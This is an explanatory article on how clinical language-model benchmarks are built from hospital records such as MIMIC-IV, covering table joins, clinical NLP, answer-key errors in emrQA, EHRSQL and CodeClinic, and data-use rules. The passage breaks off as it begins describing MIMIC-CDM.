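# Building clinical benchmarks from hospital records: extraction across tables, language processing of notes, and checking by clinicians

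## Hospital records and the parts of a test case

A clinical benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to score language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Most early benchmarks took their questions from medical licensing examinations. Newer ones increasingly start from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files in which a hospital keeps what its staff measured, ordered, billed and wrote about each patient. An EHR contains structured data, stored in the fields of database tables, such as laboratory values, prescriptions and diagnosis codes. It also contains clinical notes, which are free text, such as radiology reports and the discharge summaries that doctors write when patients leave.

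Hospital staff create records for care and billing, not to test models. A nurse charts a blood pressure for the next shift, and a coder assigns a diagnosis so that the hospital can send a bill. To turn these records into test questions, benchmark developers have to decide which patients to use, which entries belong together, what to ask and what counts as the right answer. They usually do this with a program because there are many patients. A mistake in any of these decisions affects the scores. For example, a model that reads the chart correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

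### Why exam questions were not enough

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, contrast the clean, grammatical prose of exam questions with real records, which are full of abbreviations, uneven layout and non-standard phrases. Leading models also had little room left to improve on the exams. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but 45% to 69% on tests that imitate clinical work.

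BRIDGE is a benchmark of clinical text in nine languages. The best of 95 models scored 44.8% on it but as high as 92 on standardized medical exams, according to *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, whose researchers led the project.

The two figures are on different scales, though. An exam score is the share of questions answered correctly, while the BRIDGE score is an average, over all tasks, of whichever measure suits each task. The BRIDGE score therefore does not mean that the model failed more than half of the tasks, although Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) interprets it that way. The average also hides how much a model's scores vary between tasks. In the 2025 version of the study, which covered 52 models and 87 tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 on judging whether one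 statement follows from another and 9.9 on translating text into standard codes.

Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5 when the prompt included five solved examples, so part of the gap probably comes from models not knowing the conventions of each task. Of the 87 tasks, 19 use online consultations and 68 use hospital notes or published case reports. Wu and colleagues took their answer keys from the original datasets, where some of the answers are labels that earlier researchers derived from table fields. If any of those labels are wrong, a model that reads the text perfectly still cannot score 100.

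### What MIMIC-IV contains

Benchmarks of this kind usually draw on MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database of records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024) covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 223,452 stayed in the hospital at least once, for 546,028 stays in all. The other 141,175 only visited the emergency department. The database excludes people who came for planned surgery and never needed emergency or intensive care.

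| Content | Table | One row holds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | *patients* | one person, with sex, age and any date of death |
| Admissions | *admissions* | one hospital stay, with its start and end |
| Diagnosis codes | *diagnoses_icd* | one diagnosis billed for a stay |
| Laboratory results | *labevents* | one measurement on one sample |
| Prescriptions | *prescriptions* | one medication order |
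| Drugs given | *emar* | one administration at the bedside |
| Discharge summaries | *discharge* | one summary of a stay |
| Radiology reports | *radiology* | one report on an imaging study |

Some of these tables are easy to misread. The diagnosis table, for example, lists the conditions the hospital billed for, not necessarily those the patient had. According to MIMIC's documentation for the *diagnoses_icd* table, trained staff read the signed notes and assign the codes at discharge, using ICD, a standard classification of diagnoses and procedures. The codes are ordered roughly by importance, but billing rules distort the ranking. Sepsis, for instance, has to come second, after the infectious agent. Benchmarks that use billing codes as their answer key therefore also reflect billing practices.

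Medication records are also easy to misread. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, explain that *prescriptions* holds orders, while *emar* holds what staff gave after scanning the patient's wristband and the drug. The hospital introduced the scanning system between 2014 and 2016. For earlier stays on the general wards, an order is often the only record available to answer a question such as "Did the patient receive heparin?" In the detail table for *emar*, a 200 mg dose made up of two 100 mg units takes three rows, one for the whole administration and one for each unit, so a query that counts each row as a dose reports three doses.

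The notes are in a separate dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427 patients. It does not include admission notes or daily progress notes. A discharge summary covers the chief complaint, the history of the present illness, past medical history, examinations, the hospital course and the discharge diagnoses.

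The doctor who writes a discharge summary already knows how the stay ended. If a test case asks a model to work out the diagnosis from the patient's complaints, the later sections of the summary reveal it. Text or data in a test case that reveals the answer is called leakage.

To protect identities, the makers of the database removed the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from the summaries and replaced every identifier they found with three underscores. Clinicians usually record smoking and living conditions under Social History, so the text may not answer questions on those topics. The makers deliberately did not clean the data, and they warn that implausible values may remain.

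### Identifiers and clocks

Cross-table extraction combines one patient's data from several tables and notes by matching patient, admission and time. In MIMIC-IV, *subject_id* identifies a person, *hadm_id* a hospital stay, and *stay_id* a period in one type of unit, such as the ICU. Each note has its own *note_id*, which begins with the patient's *subject_id*. Laboratory rows identify tests by numeric item codes, so a program has to look up each code in a dictionary table to find the name of the test, such as potassium.

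These keys don't always link a record to its hospital stay. According to MIMIC's documentation page for laboratory results, *labevents*, 59,327,830 results in version 2.1 have times that fall within a hospital stay, but only 58,131,956 of them carry that stay's *hadm_id*. A program that matches on the identifier alone misses the other 1.2 million, about 2%.

The definition of an ICU stay is uncertain too. According to MIMIC's *Patient identifiers*, a patient who returns to the ICU within 24 hours keeps the same *stay_id*. The notes to the 2024 release instead describe giving separate numbers to ICU stays with another ward in between and leaving researchers to decide whether to merge them. A benchmark builder counting a patient's ICU stays has to find out which rule the data follow. Some laboratory item codes also changed by accident between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and version 3.1 restored them,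 so a query written for one release can fetch the wrong test, or nothing, from another.

Every laboratory result has two times. *Charttime* is usually when staff took the sample, and *storetime* is when the result became available to them. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and the result arrives at 7:30. A test case that includes everything charted by 7:00 then gives the model a result that no doctor had at that hour. Discharge summaries have the same two columns. According to MIMIC's *discharge*, *storetime* is usually when the author completed and signed the summary, and *charttime* may be before the author finished writing it.

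The makers shifted all of each patient's dates by a single random offset, into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals within a patient's record, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have come to the hospital years apart. The only information about real dates is a three-year range for each patient, such as 2017 to 2019.

### The four parts of a test case

A test case is one item of a benchmark. It consists of the patient context given to the model, a question or task, a reference answer (also called the label) and a grading rule that turns the model's reply into a score. In an invented example, the context is the laboratory results and medication orders from one hospital stay, and the task is to find the highest creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in the first 48 hours. The reference answer is 2.1 mg/dL, and the grading rule accepts any number within 0.05 mg/dL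 of it.

A poor grading rule can spoil a test case whose other parts are sound. A rule that demanded an exact match of text, for example, would fail the reply "2.10 mg/dL" if the reference answer were written "2.1 mg/dL". *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that models often miscount when a task requires the exact character positions of a medical term, and so lose credit for terms they identified correctly.

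Building a test case begins with choosing patients, and each filter excludes some of them. Requiring a discharge summary for each stay removes at least 23% of stays, because the January 2023 releases offer at most 331,794 summaries for 431,231 stays. The remaining patients may differ from those excluded, and the resulting distortion is called selection bias. Requiring chest X-rays narrows the group further, since the linked image collection covers only emergency patients from 2011 to 2016.

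The choice of patients also affects whether a model's training data may include the test patients. MIMIC-IV overlaps with its predecessor, MIMIC-III, for the years 2008 to 2012, so a model trained on MIMIC-III notes may already have seen records from some patients in a MIMIC-IV test set. Patients have new identifiers in MIMIC-IV, so the two databases can't be matched by patient number. However, the developers provide a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only people absent from MIMIC-IV.

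Next the builder joins the tables. For the creatinine question, a program finds the stay in *admissions*, looks up the item code for creatinine, takes that patient's rows with that code from *labevents* and keeps the samples drawn within 48 hours of admission. If the program matches on *hadm_id* alone and the highest result has no *hadm_id*, the reference answer will be too low. Readers of the finished test case could not spot the error, because the same faulty join probably produced the patient context too. The builder must also decide whether to count a sample drawn in the emergency department an hour before formal admission.

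If a question depends on notes, a program has to process the text before anyone can write the question and set the reference answer. Questions come from fixed templates, clinicians or a language model. The reference answer may be the result of a database query, a billing code, a phrase that an annotator marked in a note, or a model's output that a person approved. The benchmark also has to include questions that the record cannot answer, such as one about the creatinine level of a patient who never had it measured. The correct reply is then an abstention, a statement that the record does not allow an answer. Without such cases, a benchmark rewards models that always produce a number.

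The last step is checking, which many builders seem to skip. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that 31 (55%) had no clear data audit or expert review. A language model gave the initial ratings, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. The ratings are based on public papers, code and websites, so some builders may have done audits without reporting them.

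### From a note to coded facts

A program cannot query a sentence as it queries a table. It first has to turn the sentence into coded facts, and the chain of steps that does so is a natural language processing (NLP) pipeline. Take an invented note of two sentences:

> Past medical history: heart attack in 2015. Assessment: SOB since this morning, likely pneumonia, no evidence of MI.

*Launching into clinical space with medspaCy* (Eyre, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps as implemented in medspaCy, a free software library for clinical text. The program first splits the text into sentences and sections. This is hard because clinicians write in fragments and use spaces and line breaks as punctuation. In the invented note, the headings "Past medical history" and "Assessment" mark two sections, and a medspaCy user can set a rule that treats every condition under the first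 heading as past.

Then the program looks for medical terms, such as "heart attack", "SOB" (shortness of breath), "pneumonia" and "MI" (myocardial infarction, the medical name for a heart attack), using either hand-written patterns or a trained model. It maps each term to a standard vocabulary, often the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large catalogue of medical concepts. The program must map "heart attack" and "MI" to the same concept even though they share no words. MedspaCy does the mapping by approximate dictionary matching.

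What remains is to assign assertion status, which records whether the writer presents a condition as present, absent, possible, past, hypothetical or a relative's. MedspaCy uses an algorithm called ConText, which searches the surrounding sentence for modifiers such as "likely" or "no evidence of" and links them to the terms they govern. Time comes partly from such phrases ("in 2015", "since this morning") and partly from the section. A correct result looks like this:

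| Words in the note | Concept | Assertion status | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | myocardial infarction | past | 2015 |
| SOB | shortness of breath | present | today |
| pneumonia | pneumonia | possible | today |
| MI | myocardial infarction | absent | today |

A keyword search for heart attacks would match this patient twice, but neither match means the patient is having one now. The program must also work out which words each modifier applies to. If it applied "likely" to everything that follows, it would record the absent heart attack as a possible one. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports that such mentions make up 11.5% of all mentions in its MIMIC-IV notes.

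Errors also pass from one step to the next. In the pipeline that *A Joint Neural Baseline for Concept, Assertion, and Relation Extraction* (2026) uses for comparison, the assertion model works on the concepts that an earlier model predicted, and the model that finds relations between concepts works on the output of both. If the first model misses a term, that term never gets a status. If three steps are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three are right for only about 73% of the facts.

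A large language model can attempt all of these steps at once, but hospitals still use rule-based systems. *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (Shi and Bucher, 2025) says this is because the systems are efficient and easy to interpret. Shi and Bucher used language models only during development, to find relevant passages and suggest keywords for the rules.

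Language models are particularly weak at mapping terms to a vocabulary, as the score of 9.9 on BRIDGE's coding tasks suggests, and they sometimes invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations* isolates mapping errors by giving models the term already marked, so that a wrong code cannot result from missing the term.

### Measuring the work

Precision is the share of a program's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should have found that it found. A program that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, so neither figure means much alone. Researchers often combine them in the F1 score, their harmonic mean.

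The US Department of Veterans Affairs used medspaCy to flag notes that probably mentioned a positive COVID-19 test, so that staff could prioritize them for manual review. Eyre and colleagues report a precision of 82.5% and a recall of 94.2%, which means that about 175 of every 1,000 flags were false alarms and the program missed about 58 of every 1,000 cases it should have caught. This tradeoff works well when people review the flags. If a benchmark builder used the same flags as reference answers without that review, more than one in six "positive" labels would be wrong.

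Both measures need a trusted answer to compare against, which usually comes from people marking the text by hand. Text marked this way is scarce. The public part of the i2b2/VA 2010 corpus, which researchers use to train and test systems for these steps, has 426 documents.

People disagree as well, so careful builders have two or more reviewers judge the same items and report inter-rater agreement, that is, how often independent reviewers reach the same judgement. The simplest form is raw agreement, the share of items on which they concur. It flatters reviewers who say yes to nearly everything, since they would often concur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

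kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own overall rate of yes and no but answered independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians check 100 reference answers and each accepts 90. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10, so they agree on 90. By chance alone, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement, pe, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This value is low because at least one clinician rejected 15 answers, which are the ones the audit was meant to catch, but both rejected only 5 of them.

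If each clinician had accepted only half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. A low kappa can therefore result from bad items being rare as well as from careless reviewing, so readers need to see the acceptance rates alongside it. Kappa is also less precise with fewer items. When two reviewers for Gong and colleagues tested a data-extraction form on five studies, their kappa was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.99.

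Adjudication is a decision by one or more clinicians on whether a reference answer is correct. When reviewers disagree, they sometimes discuss the answer first, and sometimes a third person breaks the tie. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer, because two people who see the same plausible but wrong suggestion may both approve it.

### Who may use the data, and with which models

MIMIC-IV is public, but PhysioNet, the research-data platform that distributes it, gives the files only to credentialed users, who must complete a course on research with human data, name a reference and sign a data use agreement. In a June notice in its *Latest News* (2026), PhysioNet warned applicants of significant delays after staffing changes. Since July 2025 it has also blocked users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain controlled-access datasets, to comply with a US Department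 of Justice rule.

The PhysioNet licence forbids users to identify patients, share access or use the data for anything except lawful scientific research. The makers of MIMIC-IV also treat derived datasets as sensitive and want them shared only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. Researchers therefore cannot post a benchmark containing MIMIC notes on an open website, as they can with exam questions. This restriction also makes the test material less likely to be in a model's training data already. Chen and colleagues found that 49 of their 56 benchmarks did nothing about that risk.

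Most of the leading language models run only as online services, so the agreement limits their use with MIMIC data. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers not to send the data to companies such as OpenAI, but suggested services they could use instead, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review switched off. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) replaced that advice in September 2025 and endorses no provider. It repeats that the agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through APIs, and strongly recommends models that researchers run on their own machines.

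Despite its prohibition, the 2025 notice sets conditions for using a cloud service. Researchers must verify that the provider retains nothing, does not train on the data and lets no employee read it. PhysioNet adds that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, given how services log and cache requests, and that researchers should avoid any service whose practices they cannot fully verify. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the prohibition, since a strict reading of it would rule out every outside service. The notice was still on PhysioNet's news page in November 2026, and no later notice had replaced it.

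The rule makes some models easier to test than others. Any credentialed team with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. To test a closed model, the team needs a contract with the right terms and has to keep checking whether they change. A model may therefore be missing from the results of a MIMIC-based benchmark because of its provider's data policy rather than its ability. The rule also applies to building the benchmark, since a builder who asks a language model to write questions from MIMIC notes, or to extract the reference answers, is sending it patient data. The same terms therefore limit which models' mistakes can end up in the answer key.

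## Template questions answered from annotations and database queries: emrQA and EHRSQL

Benchmark builders can produce hundreds of thousands of questions about hospital records without a language model. They write question templates, such as "What is the dosage of {medication}?", and a program fills the blanks from each patient's record. The answer comes from a label that an expert has already put on a note, or from the result of a database query. Later builders let language models write the questions, but templates are still in use. People do the careful work once per template, and the program repeats it for every patient, along with any mistakes they made.

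### How emrQA turned labelled notes into questions

Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, started from notes that experts had already labelled for the i2b2 challenges, a series of competitions in clinical language processing. The experts had labelled drugs and their doses, medical problems, tests and treatments. Pampari and colleagues turned the labels into questions and answers in four steps:

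1. They collected questions that doctors ask. A poll of physicians at the US Veterans Administration gave 976, an observational study gave 15, and an earlier project gave 5,696. In that project, which *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018) describes, eleven medical students wrote questions about 71 patient records and answered 1,747 of them.
2. A program found the medical terms in each question and replaced them with their type, so that "What is the dosage of insulin?" became "What is the dosage of {medication}?" Experts corrected the roughly 2,000 rough templates, which left 680.
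3. A physician wrote a logical form for each template, a formal statement of what it asks. "How was the {problem} managed?" and "What treatments for {problem} has this patient tried?" share a logical form, so they count as rewordings of one question. The 680 templates have only 94 logical forms between them.
4. A program filled the templates from the labels. Where an expert had linked nitroglycerin to a dose of 40 mg, the program produced "What is the dosage of nitroglycerin?" and took the answer from the line of the note that contains the dose.

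The reference answer is the whole line, not just "40 mg", because Pampari and colleagues thought doctors need the surrounding words to make decisions.

emrQA contains 455,837 question-answer pairs from 2,425 notes. More than half (255,908) come from the 261 notes of the medication challenge, about 980 per note.

The labels also limit what the benchmark can ask. The experts had labelled only what each competition needed. Nobody had labelled how much a patient smokes, for example, so the template for that question has no answers. Only 53% of the question types have answers. The medication labels also do not show which phrases refer to the same thing, so the program could not gather every valid answer. Pampari and colleagues found that 6% of questions had other possible answers that emrQA leaves out, and a model that gives one of these is marked wrong.

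### What the 2020 audit found

Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, drew 50 question-answer pairs at random from each of emrQA's two main subsets, Medication and Relation. Two experts rated every reference answer from 1 (irrelevant or incorrect) to 5 (perfect). They also marked the correct answers themselves, and Yue and colleagues compared these with emrQA's. In the table, "exact match" is the share of identical answers, and F1 measures how many words the two answers share.

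| Subset | Mean rating | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 3.92 | 26% | 74.7 |
| Relation | 4.75 | 92% | 95.4 |

The Medication answers are poor because many sentences in those notes run over two or more lines, and emrQA takes only the line with the label. One reference answer is missing the first half of a sentence about replacing the patient's clindamycin with Flagyl, another antibiotic, and includes an unrelated remark that the patient had no fever by discharge. Yue and colleagues tried to repair the answers with sentence-splitting tools and found it very hard.

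These figures limit how high a model can score. If an expert's answers reach an F1 of only 74.7 against the answer key, a model that reads the notes perfectly should score about the same. The best model, DocReader, scored 70.5 on Medication and 94.9 on Relation, so it had almost no room to improve. Pampari and colleagues had tested the same model on emrQA and got an F1 of 60.6, compared with 78.8 on SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia. They took this to mean that medical records are hard to read. The two teams scored the model differently, but the audit suggests that flaws in the answer key caused some of the gap.

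Yue and colleagues then examined 50 of DocReader's errors in each subset and traced 90% of them to the dataset. For instance, the answer "He had no known drug allergies" counted as an error because the reference answer also included the heading "ALLERGIES:".

The questions were also easier than they looked. In 96% of the Medication sample and all of the Relation sample, the answer contained the key phrase of the question, because the program takes the drug's name from the same label that locates the answer. A model can therefore often find the right line by matching words. Only 2% of the errors seemed to come from missing medical knowledge, although Pampari and colleagues had judged that 39% of questions need general or medical knowledge. The 2% covers only errors, so it leaves out questions that a model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

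emrQA is also repetitive. DocReader did about as well when trained on 20% of the Medication questions, or 5% of the Relation questions, as when trained on all of them. To test what it had learned, medical experts wrote 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. DocReader's F1 was 94.9 on the Relation test set, but 71.6 on 12 new questions that used emrQA's templates with unfamiliar terms, 57.3 on 21 reworded questions, and 35.4 on 17 questions of a new kind. These groups are small, but the scores of ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, fell in the same order.

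### EHRSQL: questions from hospital staff

emrQA can answer only what annotators happened to label. If the data are in tables, a builder can compute the answer instead, with a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The model's task is then to turn a question into SQL, and a grader runs the model's query and compares the result with that of the reference query.

For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled staff at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea about what they look up in the record. The 222 respondents, who included doctors, nurses, insurance reviewers and records staff, supplied 1,742 questions. They did not see how the database was organized, so they asked questions whether or not its tables held the answers. Lee and colleagues merged duplicates and added variants, which gave 174 answerable templates and 56 unanswerable ones.

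Four graduate students spent five months writing the reference queries, one set for MIMIC-III and one for eICU, a database of intensive care stays from many US hospitals. One person wrote each query and another reviewed it. A program then filled the templates with values from the database and kept a question only if its query ran and returned at least one valid answer. The final dataset has about 24,400 questions, and their queries use 2.4 tables on average.

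The staff's questions often referred to time, and 93% of EHRSQL's queries use a time column, compared with 13% in Spider, a general text-to-SQL benchmark. EHRSQL has three types of time expression, which limit the whole period ("since 2104"), limit the gap between two events ("within two months"), or pick out a single event ("the first"). Each expression is paired with a piece of SQL, so the program can add the words to the question and the condition to the query at the same time.

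Phrases such as "last year" depend on the current date, which a historical database does not have. Lee and colleagues moved every patient's first visit to a random point between 2100 and 2105, set the current time to 23:59 on December 31, 2105, and deleted all later records. Patients with no discharge time count as still in the hospital. "Last year" then means the calendar year 2104, while "one year ago" means exactly 23:59 on December 31, 2104.

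Questions that cannot be answered from the database make up a third of EHRSQL's validation and test sets but do not appear in its training set. Some need outside knowledge, such as which drug to avoid during a procedure. Others ask for data that the tables do not hold, such as a patient's next appointment. Lee and colleagues trained the general-purpose model T5 on EHRSQL and tested it on MIMIC-III. When it had to answer every question, it answered 95.4% of the answerable ones correctly, but only 64.0% of all its answers were right. When it refused the questions it was least certain about, 88.8% of its answers were right and it still answered 91.1% of the answerable questions correctly. Lee and colleagues set the cutoff to reject a third of the questions because they knew that a third were unanswerable, but a hospital would not know that share.

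A model that fails to abstain can give a plausible but wrong number. T5 was asked how long one patient's catheter procedure took, and it wrote a query that ran and returned 8.6 days, the length of a hospital stay.

To protect privacy, Lee and colleagues shuffled EHRSQL's diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and test results among patients while keeping the times, so the answer to a question about one patient usually mixes data from several. They also generated the hospital costs by random sampling. A high score therefore shows that a model can write the query, but is not evidence that it can understand a patient's case.

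*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a later version of EHRSQL that uses MIMIC-IV, with newly reworded questions, a new training and test split, and more unanswerable questions. In this version, models should also abstain from questions they would probably get wrong.

### One question worked into a query

One EHRSQL question asks how many patients were prescribed aspirin EC (coated aspirin) within two months after a venous catheter procedure, up to four years ago. Three tables hold the necessary data. *Procedures_icd* lists procedures and *prescriptions* lists drug orders, both by hospital stay, and *admissions* shows which patient each stay belongs to. This shortened version follows the logic of the reference query:

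```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT a1.subject_id)
FROM procedures_icd p
JOIN admissions a1     ON a1.hadm_id = p.hadm_id
JOIN admissions a2     ON a2.subject_id = a1.subject_id
JOIN prescriptions rx  ON rx.hadm_id = a2.hadm_id
WHERE p.icd9_code = '3893'
  AND rx.drug = 'aspirin ec'
  AND rx.startdate > p.charttime
  AND rx.startdate <= datetime(p.charttime, '+2 months')
  AND rx.startdate <= '2101-12-31 23:59:00'
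```

The query starts from the procedure, finds the patient and all of that patient's stays, and then searches those stays for aspirin orders. It uses *admissions* twice because the patient may have received the aspirin during a later stay. The code 3893 stands for the catheter procedure. The last line expresses "four years ago", counted back from the end of 2105. It also applies to the procedure, because the aspirin has to come afterwards.

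Now take three invented patients, all treated in 2101:

| Patient | Stay with the catheter | Catheter placed | Aspirin ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 1 to 9 | March 2 | March 3, same stay |
| B | April 1 to 8 | April 2 | May 11, next stay |
| C | June 1 to 5 | June 2 | December 2, next stay |

A doctor would count both patients A and B, but the query counts only B, although its logic is sound. MIMIC-III has no procedure times, so Lee and colleagues assigned each procedure the patient's discharge time. Patient A's catheter is therefore dated March 9, after the aspirin order. Drugs ordered during the same stay as a procedure thus never count as coming after it.

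Mistakes in the query change the answer again:

| Version | Patients counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual procedure times | A and B | 2 |
| Procedure time set to discharge | B | 1 |
| As above, but aspirin matched by stay instead of by patient | none | 0 |
| Procedure time set to discharge, without the two-month limit | B and C | 2 |

All of these versions run without an error message. Checking that a query returns a valid answer doesn't distinguish a wrong count from a right one. The last version returns the same number as the doctor's but counts the wrong patients, so a grader that compares only the results would accept it.

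Other conventions in EHRSQL have similar effects. For survival rates, a patient with no recorded death within the period counts as having survived. A patient first diagnosed in December 2105 therefore counts as having survived five years, although the data end that month. Models trained on EHRSQL can learn such conventions from the examples, but a model unfamiliar with the conventions may write a more sensible query and be marked wrong.

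### CodeClinic: answers from shared definitions

EHRSQL's four students had to decide for themselves how to represent each clinical idea in SQL. In *CodeClinic*, a benchmark built on MIMIC-IV, Ossowski, Liu and colleagues (2026) took most of those decisions from a public collection of SQL programs that MIMIC's users maintain. These programs compute *derived tables* from the raw data, such as a table of organ failure scores, and researchers have used and corrected them for years. Each of CodeClinic's 63 clinical concepts corresponds to one derived table. A program fills in question templates for up to 1,000 ICU stays per concept and reads the answers from the table, which gives 63,000 questions.

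Many derived tables use other derived tables, so Ossowski and colleagues graded each question by the longest chain of tables it depends on. The 34 concepts at Level 1, such as vital signs, come directly from the raw data. The 17 at Level 2, such as a patient's baseline creatinine, need one intermediate table. The 12 at Level 3 and above include sepsis, whose table depends on the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) and a table of suspected infections. The suspected infections table uses the times of antibiotics and cultures.

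Ossowski and colleagues gave eight models the layout of the raw tables, a tool for running queries and up to 15 rounds per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 53.1% correct overall, but its accuracy fell from 58.4% at Level 1 to 41.1% at Level 3 and above. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 53.0% correct overall and fell further, from 58.0% to 37.2%. All eight models did worse at Level 3 and above than at Level 1, though newer models may do better.

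These scores depend not only on how well the models handle long chains but also on whether they choose the same definitions as the answer key. Hospitals define sepsis screening and other concepts differently, and Ossowski and colleagues warn that grading against one fixed answer is misleading when the model does not know which definition applies. In this test the models received only the question and the table layout, so a model that used a different but defensible definition was marked wrong.

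In a second experiment, a language model wrote Python functions for each concept from medical guidelines, and the researchers had them checked against about 100 questions per concept with known answers. Access to these functions raised a small model's score from 38.1% to 45.3% overall, and from 26.3% to 34.1% at the deepest level. Some of the gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's definitions, and some from having less code to write.

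CodeClinic also has a monitoring task, in which a model follows an ICU patient for 48 hours and decides every four hours whether to continue monitoring or escalate care. The correct answers again come from fixed rules. For example, an infection stays active once it has begun, while ventilation counts only as long as it lasts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right action at 76.2% of the decision points. A program that always escalated would do about as well, because escalating is correct at 77% of the points in the full test set. The model was right at all 13 points in only 34.0% of stays, which is a stricter and more informative measure.

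With shared definitions, the builders of a benchmark make fewer decisions of their own when they write the answer key, but any error in a derived table carries over to every table built from it. A mistake in the SOFA table, for example, would also change the answers about sepsis.

### How often reference queries are wrong

Nobody knows what share of the reference queries in EHRSQL or CodeClinic is wrong, but there are estimates for BIRD and Spider, the standard tests of whether a model can turn questions on many subjects into SQL. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, estimate that about 37% of the annotations in BIRD's development set are wrong (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%), and about 27% in Spider's (21% to 33%).

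SALUS is an automatic auditor. Four language models each write their own query for a question, and the program compares the results and the structure of the queries with the reference. It then weighs the models' verdicts by how reliable each model tends to be on queries of that type. It flagged 37.2% of BIRD's tasks. Such a count includes false alarms and omits errors that the program missed, so Zhou and colleagues corrected it with 200 tasks that people had checked by hand:

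true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

On the hand-checked tasks, SALUS caught 86% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct annotations. Correcting the flagged rate of 0.372 for these mistakes gives an estimated error rate of (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09), or about 0.37. The two rates happen to be close because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out.

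The estimate depends on the judgment of the people who checked the sample. Two doctoral students reviewed each task independently, and two professors settled the disagreements. The students agreed on 86% of a larger set of 298 tasks before adjudication, with a kappa of 0.73. The checkers found errors in 68 of 200 tasks (34%) from an earlier version of BIRD, and 47 of those errors remained after BIRD's makers revised the benchmark in November 2025.

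Other audits have produced very different figures. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 tasks (52.8%) in a smaller version of BIRD and in 76 of 121 tasks (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. Earlier audits of BIRD found error rates from 7% to 50%. The audits used different samples and definitions of an error, so the exact rate is uncertain. Many of the errors resemble those in the worked example. In one, the question asks for values strictly greater than 100, but the reference query also includes 100.

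Errors on this scale can hide real differences between models. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a gap of less than 5.09 percentage points on BIRD's development set is not statistically reliable, under a worst-case assumption about how corrections would change scores. The top system led each of the next 20 by less than that.

Zhou and colleagues did not test EHRSQL, CodeClinic or any other hospital benchmark, so their percentages do not apply to them. EHRSQL's error rate could be lower, because a second person reviewed each query, or higher, because the students had to guess at many clinical conventions. Its errors would also be distributed differently. EHRSQL has about 22,500 answerable questions and 174 template queries for each of its two databases, so one wrong template query would spoil roughly 65 questions on average. This repetition also makes EHRSQL less work to audit than BIRD.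 An auditor would check 174 queries per database, fewer than the 200 BIRD tasks that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, but would also have to check the time conditions that the program adds.

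## Assembling patient cases across tables: MIMIC-CDM and MTDiag

An EHRSQL question needs one query and has one answer, but a test of diagnosis needs a full patient case, with complaints, an examination, blood tests and scans, all from the same illness and none of them revealing the diagnosis. The builder has to gather these from several tables and from free text, and every rule for gathering them changes what the model sees.

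Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built MIMIC-CDM (CDM stands for "clinical decision making") in this way from MIMIC-IV. It covers 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain and turned out to have one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Abdominal pain accounts for about a tenth of emergency visits, and standard tests separate these four diseases well.

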